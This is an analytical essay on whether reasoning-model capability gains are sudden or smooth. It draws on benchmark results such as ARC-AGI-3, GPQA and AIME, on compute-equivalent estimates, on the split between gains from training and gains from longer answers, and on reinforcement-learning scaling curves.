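Another reply is that the jump can still matter even though the curve is smooth. Wei argues in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people usually want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is not much use to them even if it earns partial credit. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) makes a similar point with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. She jumps gradually higher as she trains, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

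Steady improvement can carry a model past the threshold where it becomes useful, so a sudden gain in usefulness doesn't show that the model itself changed suddenly. The first transatlantic aeroplanes crossed a real threshold without a sudden improvement in aircraft. The threshold is sharper for some uses than for others. Software that runs unattended must get nearly every step right. But if answers are easy to check, a model that succeeds only 20 percent of the time may already be useful, because ten independent attempts will include at least one success 89 percent of the time.

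### An experiment on long tasks

To measure how errors build up in practice, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On each turn, the model received one of the words and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or knowledge beyond the prompt, so failures mostly reflected mistakes in carrying out simple steps.

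When the models answered directly, all but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones with equally good first-step scores, an improvement that a test of single steps would miss.

But the mistakes weren't independent. The models became less accurate as the task went on, partly because their earlier errors stayed in the conversation. The researchers showed this by making a chosen share of the earlier totals in the conversation wrong. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100, even though the researchers judged only whether the model had added the latest number correctly. Making the models larger didn't solve this.

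With reasoning mode switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier totals were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model less likely to continue whatever pattern it sees. The set-up also removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, which may have helped. Deleting older turns reduced the effect of earlier errors on non-reasoning models too, so the training may not fully explain the result.

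In a second test, each model received many words at once and had to give the total in a single reply. The researchers looked for the largest number of words each model could handle with at least 80 percent accuracy. The last column of the table shows the error rate per step that would produce each result, according to the formula.

| Model | Steps at 80 percent accuracy | Implied errors per step |
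|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, answering directly | Fewer than 4 | More than 5.4% |
| R1 | More than 100 | Less than 0.22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.052% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |

GPT-5 managed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference that would amount to less than a fifth of a percentage point on a test of single steps. R1's lead over V3, however, is large on either measure, and its implied error rate is less than a twentieth of V3's. That comparison is a little misleading, since V3 had to produce the total at once while R1 could write out each addition. Non-reasoning models also handled many more steps when the researchers prompted them to write out their working. R1's gain therefore reflects a real change in how the models did the task, but training accounts for only part of it.

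Adding up numbers is an artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### What happens when a model repairs its mistakes

In the formula, a single mistake fails the whole task, which poorly describes a reasoning model that can notice an error and go back. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps but catches and fixes 90 percent of those mistakes before they affect the result. Its effective error rate is 0.1 percent, so the length of task it completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, even though its first attempt at each step is no better than before.

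A model that learned to check its work could therefore gain as much as one that became ten times as accurate. If it quickly learned to do so, the sudden gain on long tasks would reflect a sudden change in the model. But checking doesn't always work. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total on every turn, Google's Gemma 3 models did better at first but filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself.

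Errors can also cluster in particular tasks, so average accuracy on single steps isn't enough to predict how a model will do on long tasks. A model might make no mistakes on half of its tasks and get 2 percent of steps wrong on the other half. Its average accuracy would be 99 percent per step, but it would complete 57 percent of 100-step tasks, compared with 37 percent if the errors were spread evenly.

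### Sharper steps in reasoning training

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to explain why reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can seem to produce new abilities. In its example, a model that gets each step right 30 percent of the time completes a five-step problem 0.24 percent of the time. If training raises accuracy per step to 70 percent, a little more than double, the model completes the problem 17 percent of the time, about 69 times as often.

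To test the idea, researchers used four systems of symbolic operations, including moves on a Rubik's Cube and arithmetic in a cipher. They trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families only on problems with one operation, then tested them on problems with two to five. Before training, a model had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6 percent of those problems at least once in eight attempts, with an average success rate of about 60 percent on the ones they solved. The product of the accuracies on the separate steps also predicted success on the whole problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

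This is good evidence that practice on short steps can carry over to longer problems not included in training. It is weaker evidence that the underlying improvement was gradual. The average training reward rose sharply from near zero in a run of only 100 updates, so performance on single steps seems to have improved quickly too.

Whether the study counts a problem as impossible for a model also depends on the number of attempts. At a success rate of 0.24 percent per attempt, a model has a 27 percent chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 tries, and a 99 percent chance in 2,000. Some of the problems the models had never solved may just have needed more attempts.

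### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a model earns less credit if it finishes a game with many wasted actions.

When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. Over those six months, the ECI rose roughly 7 points, which is its usual rate.

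A threshold in the test could explain some of the difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly binary pattern in which a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works. The ECI formula gives a rough estimate of how sharp the threshold would have to be. On the original ARC-AGI, already a steep benchmark, rising from 0.5 to 62.7 percent would take about 27 ECI points, or nearly two years of progress at the current rate. For a 7-point ECI gain to produce the same rise, ARC-AGI-3 would have to be about four times as steep. That is possible, but models may also have improved faster at exploring unfamiliar games than at most other tasks. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

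The result also depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what information carries over from earlier steps. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For GPT-6 Astra, these features preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

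| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming the test for a low score, but ARC Prize's results with GPT-6 Astra support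 the same explanation.

Many people, including TNW in its launch coverage, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the gain was still very large, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent.

All three record-setting models had already been trained to reason, so these results don't measure what that training added. Setting GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort to "none" doesn't undo the training. The table does suggest that longer reasoning helps when the model can't keep its earlier thoughts, since the score on the Standard harness rises from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at maximum. However, the score with no effort is 35.2 percent, which is higher than at low effort, and effort makes almost no difference on the other harness.

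ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in the capabilities of leading models. That may well be right for games like these, since the model beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96 percent of levels when run at maximum effort on the Provider Adapter harness. But there was no comparable jump in the ECI when GPT-6 Astra came out, so the description fits this kind of task better than capability in general.

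### Capability has no natural units

Whether progress looks steady depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Equal distances on a capability scale, like equal differences in IQ points, don't necessarily represent equal amounts of improvement.

The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose by about 30 points in the four months to July, then by 33 more in the next six weeks. In points per month, the pace tripled. But on the S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, going from 0.5 to 30 percent takes more than three times as much improvement as going from 30 to 63 percent. Measured that way, the pace was nearly constant. We can't use the ECI to decide which description is right, because it assumes that curve, and a different one might fit the scores about as well.

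METR's time horizon has the same problem. It rose from 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to about 17 hours for the best model the following April. Measured in minutes, that five-month gain was two and a half times the total gain of all the years before it. But it amounted to fewer than two doublings, compared with nearly six between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The trend therefore looks steady partly because people usually plot it in doublings.

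The order of the scores is more dependable than the distances between them. Stretching the ECI scale could change how large o1's lead looks, but Alibaba's non-reasoning Qwen3 Instruct, released seven months after o1, would still score below it.

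## How large was the gain, and how much of it came from longer answers?

By a rough estimate, the first reasoning models did about as well on tests of mathematics and science as their predecessors might have done with ten times as much pre-training compute. Most of this gain seems to disappear when a reasoning model has to answer as briefly as its predecessor did. But models without reasoning training benefit little from longer answers, so the gain depends on both the training and the longer answers.

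### Turning a higher score into compute

It's hard to say whether 10 more points on a science test is a bigger improvement than 20 more on a mathematics test. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI avoided this problem by asking how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Researchers call this the compute-equivalent gain and use it to compare many kinds of improvement in AI methods.

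Ho and Berg began with a family of models from one developer, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve relating each model's score on a benchmark to its pre-training compute. They then found the reasoning model's score on the curve and read off the compute that would normally produce it. Finally, they divided that by the non-reasoning model's actual training compute:

compute-equivalent gain = compute the curve gives for the reasoning model's score / compute of the non-reasoning model

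Suppose, using invented numbers, that the curve puts the non-reasoning model at 50 percent and a model with ten times its compute at 75 percent. A reasoning model that scores 75 percent then has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. If the curve were twice as steep, a non-reasoning model would need only 3.2 times the compute to reach 75 percent, so the gain would be 3.2. The gain therefore depends on the steepness of the curve as well as on the reasoning model's score.

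On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 at its high reasoning setting had a gain of roughly 9x over GPT-4o. Ho and Berg also looked at two mathematics benchmarks, other versions of o1, o3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their estimates ranged from 1x (no gain) to 100x, with a central value of around 10x. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more compute to train than the models they came from. Ho and Berg think the gain on these benchmarks was plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

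The choice of model pairs is the weakest part of the estimate. The method assumes that each reasoning model is the older model plus reasoning training, but outsiders mostly have to guess whether that's true. OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, in which case some of the gain came from a better starting model. Ho and Berg assumed that Anthropic built Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Anthropic described the new model with thinking turned off as an upgrade of the old one.

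Epoch AI had too few DeepSeek models to fit a curve, although DeepSeek's V3 and R1 look like a cleaner pair to compare. Comparing them probably understates the gain from reasoning training, because DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, which gave V3 some of the same benefit.

The curve introduces another error in the same direction. Newer GPT models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute, but the fit attributes all of their improvement to compute. This overstates the effect of compute and therefore understates how much more of it the older models would need to catch up.

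### Which tasks improved

Epoch AI compared average scores on every benchmark where it had pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10 percent of the benchmarks, and more than 5 points better on most of the others. They gained little on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken, or on a creative writing test. The gains also varied among the benchmarks where scores improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute-equivalent gain was four times as large on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME mathematics contest, as on GPQA Diamond.

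The pass@1 percentages in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the launch post for o1, show that the improvement was uneven even within one test.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 74.4 | 65.1 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 94.8 | 34.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5 | 92.8 | 33.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2 | 64.7 | 24.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6 | 69.2 | 7.6 |
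| MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 88.0 | 90.8 | 2.8 |

Physics probably improved more than biology because physics questions more often need a calculation, while biology questions more often depend on knowing a fact. A model can check a calculation by redoing it, but it can't recall a fact it never learned. MMLU scores had little room to improve in any case.

Ho and Berg suggest that the gains were largest where answers are easy to check, since checkable answers give a clear training signal and developers put a lot of effort into mathematics. One exception is AidanBench, which asks for many creative answers to open-ended questions. On it, o1 and several other reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model known for its writing. The benchmarks behind the 10 percent figure, like those in the ECI, lean toward checkable tasks, so the figure probably makes the gains look broader than they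 are.

The pattern had not changed much by 2026. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning models in 151 runs on seven benchmarks. They divided the reasoning model's gain in percentage points by how many times as many tokens it wrote, so a gain of 5 points with 5 times the tokens scores 1. AIME 2025 had the highest average score, and programming and instruction-following tests also averaged above 1. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, scored poorly. GPQA's score was low partly because non-reasoning models had become good at it, which left less to gain.

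### Separating training from length

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which let Ho and Berg estimate the effects of training and longer thinking separately. They treated the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as the effect of training, and the further improvement from turning extended thinking on as the effect of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so for a total of 10x, an even split means about 3.2x from each.

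Even with extended thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. So some of the half of the gain that Ho and Berg credited to training may have come from longer answers, as they acknowledged.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, tried to correct for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He used Epoch AI's data to plot Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote. The points lay close to a straight line, so each doubling of length added about the same number of percentage points. He then extended the line down to the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score and the line at that length is the gain from training. The rise along the line from there is the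 gain from longer answers, up to about 30 times as long.

| Benchmark | Total gain in points | At the old length | From longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 34 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 | 92% |

This method is better than comparing thinking on with thinking off, but it relies on one pair of models and extends a straight line to answers shorter than any in the data. If performance levels off at short lengths, the effect of training is larger than the estimate in the table. Ord also tried S-shaped curves for Mock AIME, where a straight line is least plausible, and still found that length contributed much more than training.

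Later work gives another reason to doubt that turning thinking off isolates the effect of training. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that 92 to 100 percent of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 models in no-thinking mode still contained some reasoning, as judged by another model.

Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, took three small models that can run with thinking on or off and trained them further with it off. They then tested the models on 120 competition mathematics problems to find out whether they had become better at answering directly or had only started to think in the mode meant to prevent it.

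Each layer of a model produces numbers called activations as the model writes. Liu and Honavar averaged these in each mode of the original model and took the difference, which gave them a direction from not thinking toward thinking. Pushing the original model in that direction, without any training, produced 92 to 110 percent of the best trained version's accuracy gain. They also removed the drift toward thinking from nine trained versions, which eliminated between 42 and 79 percent of the gain, and about 55 percent on average. Pushing in a random direction made almost no difference.

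Roughly half of the apparent improvement in direct answering depended on something like thinking. That share may not apply to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because these models had already been trained to reason and could still do so. Still, the result supports Ord's view that Epoch AI's even split attributes too much of the gain to training at a fixed length.

### Giving both kinds of model the same budget

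You can also equalize inference compute by letting a non-reasoning model make many attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B up to 256 attempts at each problem and combined the answers in several ways, including a majority vote. It still did worse than a version of the same model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The researchers also cut the reasoning model's thinking short and made it answer immediately, and as they allowed it less thinking, its performance fell to the level of the non-reasoning models.

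Pass@k is a more generous test, because the model doesn't have to pick out the right answer from its attempts. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used it to compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and R1 with V3, at equal token budgets. The non-reasoning models roughly matched the reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but fell behind on AIME 2024 and further behind on AIME 2025. People found the 2025 contest easier than the 2024 one, so the wider gap may not be because harder problems need reasoning training. The models may have seen more of the older problems during training, which would have helped the non-reasoning models keep up on them.

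Puzzles of adjustable size avoid most of this uncertainty. Shojaee and colleagues used four, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. With the same token budget, non-reasoning models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed on large ones. Small error rates matter more on large puzzles because there are more moves to get right. A 12-disk tower takes at least 4,095 moves, so a model that gets 99.9 percent of moves right would complete it less than 2 percent of the time.

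At small token budgets, even a model trained to think at length can be more accurate when it skips the thinking. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared a reasoning model's answers with and without thinking at similar budgets. Below about 3,000 tokens, skipping was more accurate. At around 3,500, thinking was more accurate if the model had one attempt, but skipping was more accurate if it had two or more. Programming was an exception, with thinking ahead on single attempts even at low budgets.

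Equal budgets aren't always fair to reasoning models, though. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) simulated limits of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens on six reasoning models that normally wrote between about 4,800 and 18,100 tokens on average. All six lost accuracy as the limits tightened, but the models that normally wrote less tended to lose less. A model that has learned to spend 18,000 tokens on a problem hasn't learned to work within 2,000, so it may score lower at that limit than it would have if the same kind of training had taught it to be brief.

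### The price of further gains

OpenAI's launch post charts o1's accuracy on AIME against reinforcement learning compute and, separately, against inference compute. Both charts show compute on a logarithmic axis spanning a factor of about 100. Ord compares their slopes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in training compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. The training slope is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. By this reasoning, using 100 times more inference compute raises accuracy about as much as using 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

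The exact number depends on how one reads the charts. If accuracy rises 33 points with each hundredfold increase in compute, a 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times the compute, less than half of Ord's figure. But a later OpenAI chart covering the training of both o1 and o3 fits his rule well, with accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 percent as compute grows 10,000-fold.

Ord also compared successive models. OpenAI (2025) said it had used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. This fits the rule, since the square root of 10 is about 3.2. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3, but that fits the rule only if OpenAI had again increased the training tenfold, and outsiders don't know whether it did.

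Increasing reinforcement learning was still cheap at first because developers used so little of it. In Ord's example, it adds 1 percent to the cost of training a model like o1, so using ten times as much adds only 10 percent. But once a developer spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached equal spending by July 2025. Ord concluded that most further gains from this kind of training would have to come from longer answers, which users pay for each time they use the model.

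Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that the gains come largely with longer chains of thought, but objects to the 10,000x figure because it rests on slopes read from a few points on charts whose compute values OpenAI had removed. A version of the charts with relative numbers confirms that the axes span a factor of 100, so Ord's reading is more reliable than this objection suggests. The paper's stronger objection is that the slope depends on the training algorithm. In experiments at much smaller scale, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, and doubling the slope of o1's training curve would be enough to close the gap that Ord found.

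Epoch AI also argues that the extra cost of longer answers is temporary. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27 percent in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold, but it did so in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate the decline, because small models trained to imitate large ones do better on benchmarks than on other work.

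Ord's exchange rate also comes mainly from hard problems on which the models still had plenty of room to improve. On multiple-choice questions, *ReasonLab* (2026) found one large improvement when reasoning was switched on and only small gains after that. At the medium setting, the models used only 7 to 20 percent of the tokens they were allowed, so a higher limit couldn't have helped much. In Wani and colleagues' data, raising GPT-5.5's effort from high to extra high added 0.3 points on GPQA Diamond and used about 1.7 times as many tokens.

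Returns also diminish at different rates in different subjects. *GIM* (2026) used an ability scale similar in design to the ECI to measure the effect of each increase in thinking. Going from low to medium added 0.42 on spatial and intuitive problems and 0.31 on logical ones. Going from medium to high added only about 0.12 on spatial and intuitive problems, but 0.26 on logical ones.

### Does a gain that needs longer answers count as a product of training?

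OpenAI's results for AIME 2024 show why it's hard to say what percentage of the gain came from each factor. Ord read the figure for o1 with little inference compute off the low end of the chart.

| Model | Little inference compute | Much more inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% (most common of 64 answers) |
| o1 | About 20% | 74.4% |

The total gain from GPT-4o to o1 is about 65 points, and about 50 of those appear only when the model has both the training and the longer answers. The split between the two therefore depends on which is added first. If training is added first, it accounts for 11 points, about a sixth of the gain, and longer answers account for the other 54. If longer answers are added first, they account for 4 points and training accounts for 61, more than nine-tenths of the gain.

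The comparison is imperfect because 64 short answers are not equivalent to one long answer, and another use of the compute might have helped GPT-4o more. But Wang and colleagues' results with Llama suggest that no simple way of using more compute with a non-reasoning model makes up the difference.

Ord's percentages use the first order. They measure what happens to a reasoning model when you take away its long answers, which someone needs to know to predict its running costs. They don't measure what the older model would have done with the same number of tokens. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) instead counts the gains from o1's methods as improvements from training, so it leaves those methods out of its definition of inference scaling.

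Length alone doesn't explain the gains well. Earlier training on human preferences also made answers longer, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the benefit as marginal. The gains also aren't always largest where the model writes the most. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b played a game in which it gathered evidence and then drew a conclusion. With more reasoning, it wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens per round while gathering evidence, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 while drawing a conclusion. But its losses fell by only 3.0 percentage points on gathering evidence, compared with 10.9 on drawing a conclusion.

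The gain therefore counts as a product of training, because training made the extra tokens useful. But it came at a much higher price per answer, so how sudden it was depends on the user's budget. Someone willing to spend 30 times as much got it as soon as the first reasoning models came out, while someone with a fixed budget would have had to wait a year and a half to a little over two years, given the rate at which Epoch AI found costs to be falling.

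## Does performance rise smoothly as reinforcement learning is scaled up?

As long as training stays stable, a model's average score on problems like the ones it trains on usually rises along a smooth curve as a developer adds reinforcement learning compute, and results from early in a run predict later ones fairly well. But the curve can include a stretch of very fast improvement. Each curve also applies to only one model and one training recipe, and developers change both between releases.

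### A forecast for a long training run

The most detailed public evidence comes from Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). They compared many variants of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours.

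The researchers took about 53,000 mathematics problems, held out 1,000 and trained the model on the rest. Every 100 training steps, they gave the model 16 attempts at each held-out problem and recorded the share of attempts that succeeded. They fitted a curve to the scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, extended it to 100,000 and kept training. The later scores stayed close to the extended curve. The same procedure worked for Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, for which a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the scores up to 45,000.

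The formula for the curve is

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R(C) is the score after C GPU-hours. R0 is the score before reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches as compute grows. Cmid is the compute at which the score is halfway from R0 to A, and B determines how steeply the score rises.

Suppose a model starts at 0.30, has a ceiling of 0.61 and reaches the midpoint between them at 2,000 GPU-hours. If B is 1, then at 200 hours Cmid / C is 10, so the model has made one-eleventh of the total gain. Its score is 0.30 + 0.31 / 11, or about 0.33. The last column of the table uses B = 1.92, which Khatri and colleagues found for the standard version of ScaleRL.

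| GPU-hours | Score if B = 1 | Score if B = 1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 20,000 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 200,000 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

With B at 1, the score rises by about 0.13 between 200 and 2,000 hours, and by the same amount again between 2,000 and 20,000. On a logarithmic axis, which gives every tenfold increase the same width, the two rises look alike. On an ordinary axis that runs to 100,000 hours, the first rise takes up less than 2 percent of the width, so the curve looks like a near-vertical jump followed by a long plateau.

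A higher B makes performance rise more steeply on either axis. Going from a tenth of the total gain to nine-tenths takes 81 times as much compute when B is 1, but about 10 times as much when B is 1.92. The curve is still smooth, so testing the model often enough would show the scores in between.

The successful forecast was also easier than it sounds because, according to the fitted curve, the model had already made about 93 percent of its total gain by the halfway point of the long run. The second half took it to about 98 percent. The forecasts for Scout and for shorter ScaleRL runs also began at around 90 percent. These forecasts are good evidence that a stable run doesn't have a late surge, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the ceiling from the first few thousand hours, when the model was still improving quickly.

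The model's score levelled off near 0.65, close to the 0.645 ceiling that the S-shaped curve had predicted. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, had wrongly predicted from the same data that the model would eventually solve every problem. When the researchers ran a shorter version of the training three times, the fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction.

### What the curve leaves out

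Khatri and colleagues usually leave roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits. During this phase, the score climbs quickly and almost in a straight line, though in less stable runs it sometimes stalls. Excluding it could hide a jump. When they included it for the long run, they got the same ceiling and steepness. But they tested that model only about once every 1,350 GPU-hours, so the early phase added just one or two data points.

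Changing the training recipe can also raise the ceiling. In the researchers' set-up, some chips generate the rollouts while others update the model. The two groups run different software, which gives slightly different probabilities for the same token, and these mismatches distort the updates. Calculating the model's last layer with more precise 32-bit numbers in both groups raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer that found such a fix between two releases could see smooth progress in both training runs and still release a model well above the old curve.

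How much a fix matters depends on the rest of the recipe. With all the other improvements in place, going back to the less precise numbers made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it did hurt Scout. In the complete recipe, most individual choices affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling more than how high the ceiling was.

Longer answers and larger models raised the performance ceiling more reliably. Increasing the limit on an answer from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but it also moved the curve's midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300, so the model with the longer limit was behind at first but ahead later. The larger model, Scout, had a ceiling of 0.710 and passed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled its maximum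 answer length, which looks like a model moving from one such curve to another partway through a run.

The smoothness is also partly a result of engineering, because the researchers chose these recipes with stability in mind. Their version of GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as the length limit cut off more and more answers. When more than about 10 percent of answers were cut off, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. GRPO doesn't always fail this way, since DeepSeek used it for all of R1-Zero's training.

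Most of the experiments covered only mathematics. In a run that mixed mathematics and programming, both scores followed smooth curves, but programming improved much more gradually. According to the fitted curves, going from a tenth to nine-tenths of the total gain required multiplying compute by about 9 in mathematics and about 56 in programming.

Scores on other benchmarks don't always follow the curve. In some runs that used fewer problems per step, they stopped improving while scores on the 1,000 reserved problems kept rising. The curve also averages over the reserved problems, so it could hide sudden gains on individual ones.

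### A straight line instead of an S

Several studies from 2026 use a simpler formula, the log-linear law:

R(C) = R0 + b × log(C / Cref)

Here R0 is the score at a reference amount of compute, Cref, and b is the slope. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, so the scores lie on a straight line when the compute axis is logarithmic. OpenAI's published chart of o1's training looks roughly like this. Ord drew his 10,000-fold figure for reinforcement learning compute from that chart.

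The law has to fail eventually because no score can go above 100 percent, and it can fail well before scores get that high. In the worked example with B at 1, a straight line through the steepest part of the S-shaped curve predicts a score of 0.63 at 20,000 GPU-hours and 0.81 at 200,000, while the curve itself gives 0.58 and 0.61.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the launch post for the first of its Muse models, reports that pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems grew log-linearly with the number of reinforcement learning steps. Accuracy on tasks outside the training set also rose smoothly. Meta is describing its own product, but the evidence is useful because leading developers rarely publish such curves.

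The length of the model's reasoning did not change smoothly, though. Meta rewarded correct answers but penalized long thinking, and on AIME and some other tests it observed what it calls a "phase transition". The model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later used more tokens again as it improved further.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested how far ahead the two laws can predict. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps and then continued training to step 350, by which point the total compute used had nearly doubled.

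The formulas fitted the first 200 steps about equally well. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The one trained on both subjects began to level off, so the S-shaped curve predicted its average score better. Forecasts for mathematics tests were good up to about twice the compute used to fit the formulas, but those for programming and planning tests were less reliable. Scores on individual tests were noisier than the average across all tests, which helps explain why broad indexes look smoother than single benchmarks.

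Cheng and colleagues also offer a theory of why both formulas work. In their simplified account, an answer begins with a choice of strategy, and training makes the model more likely to choose one that works. The probability of a good choice rises along a smooth curve, which both formulas approximate closely over a limited range. Doubling the range roughly quadruples the bound on the error, but the bound stays below 1 percent for ranges of up to 30 percent. The proof assumes a single training problem and a model that no longer gets better at carrying out its chosen strategy, so it explains the curve's shape but doesn't guarantee that real training will follow it. It is still a good reason not to read much into a close fit over a short range.

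### Games where the trend broke down

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a 2026 paper by Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives stronger grounds for doubt. The researchers trained small neural networks to play two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax, and the largest training budget was at least 100,000 times the smallest. The networks learned the games from scratch and aren't language models.

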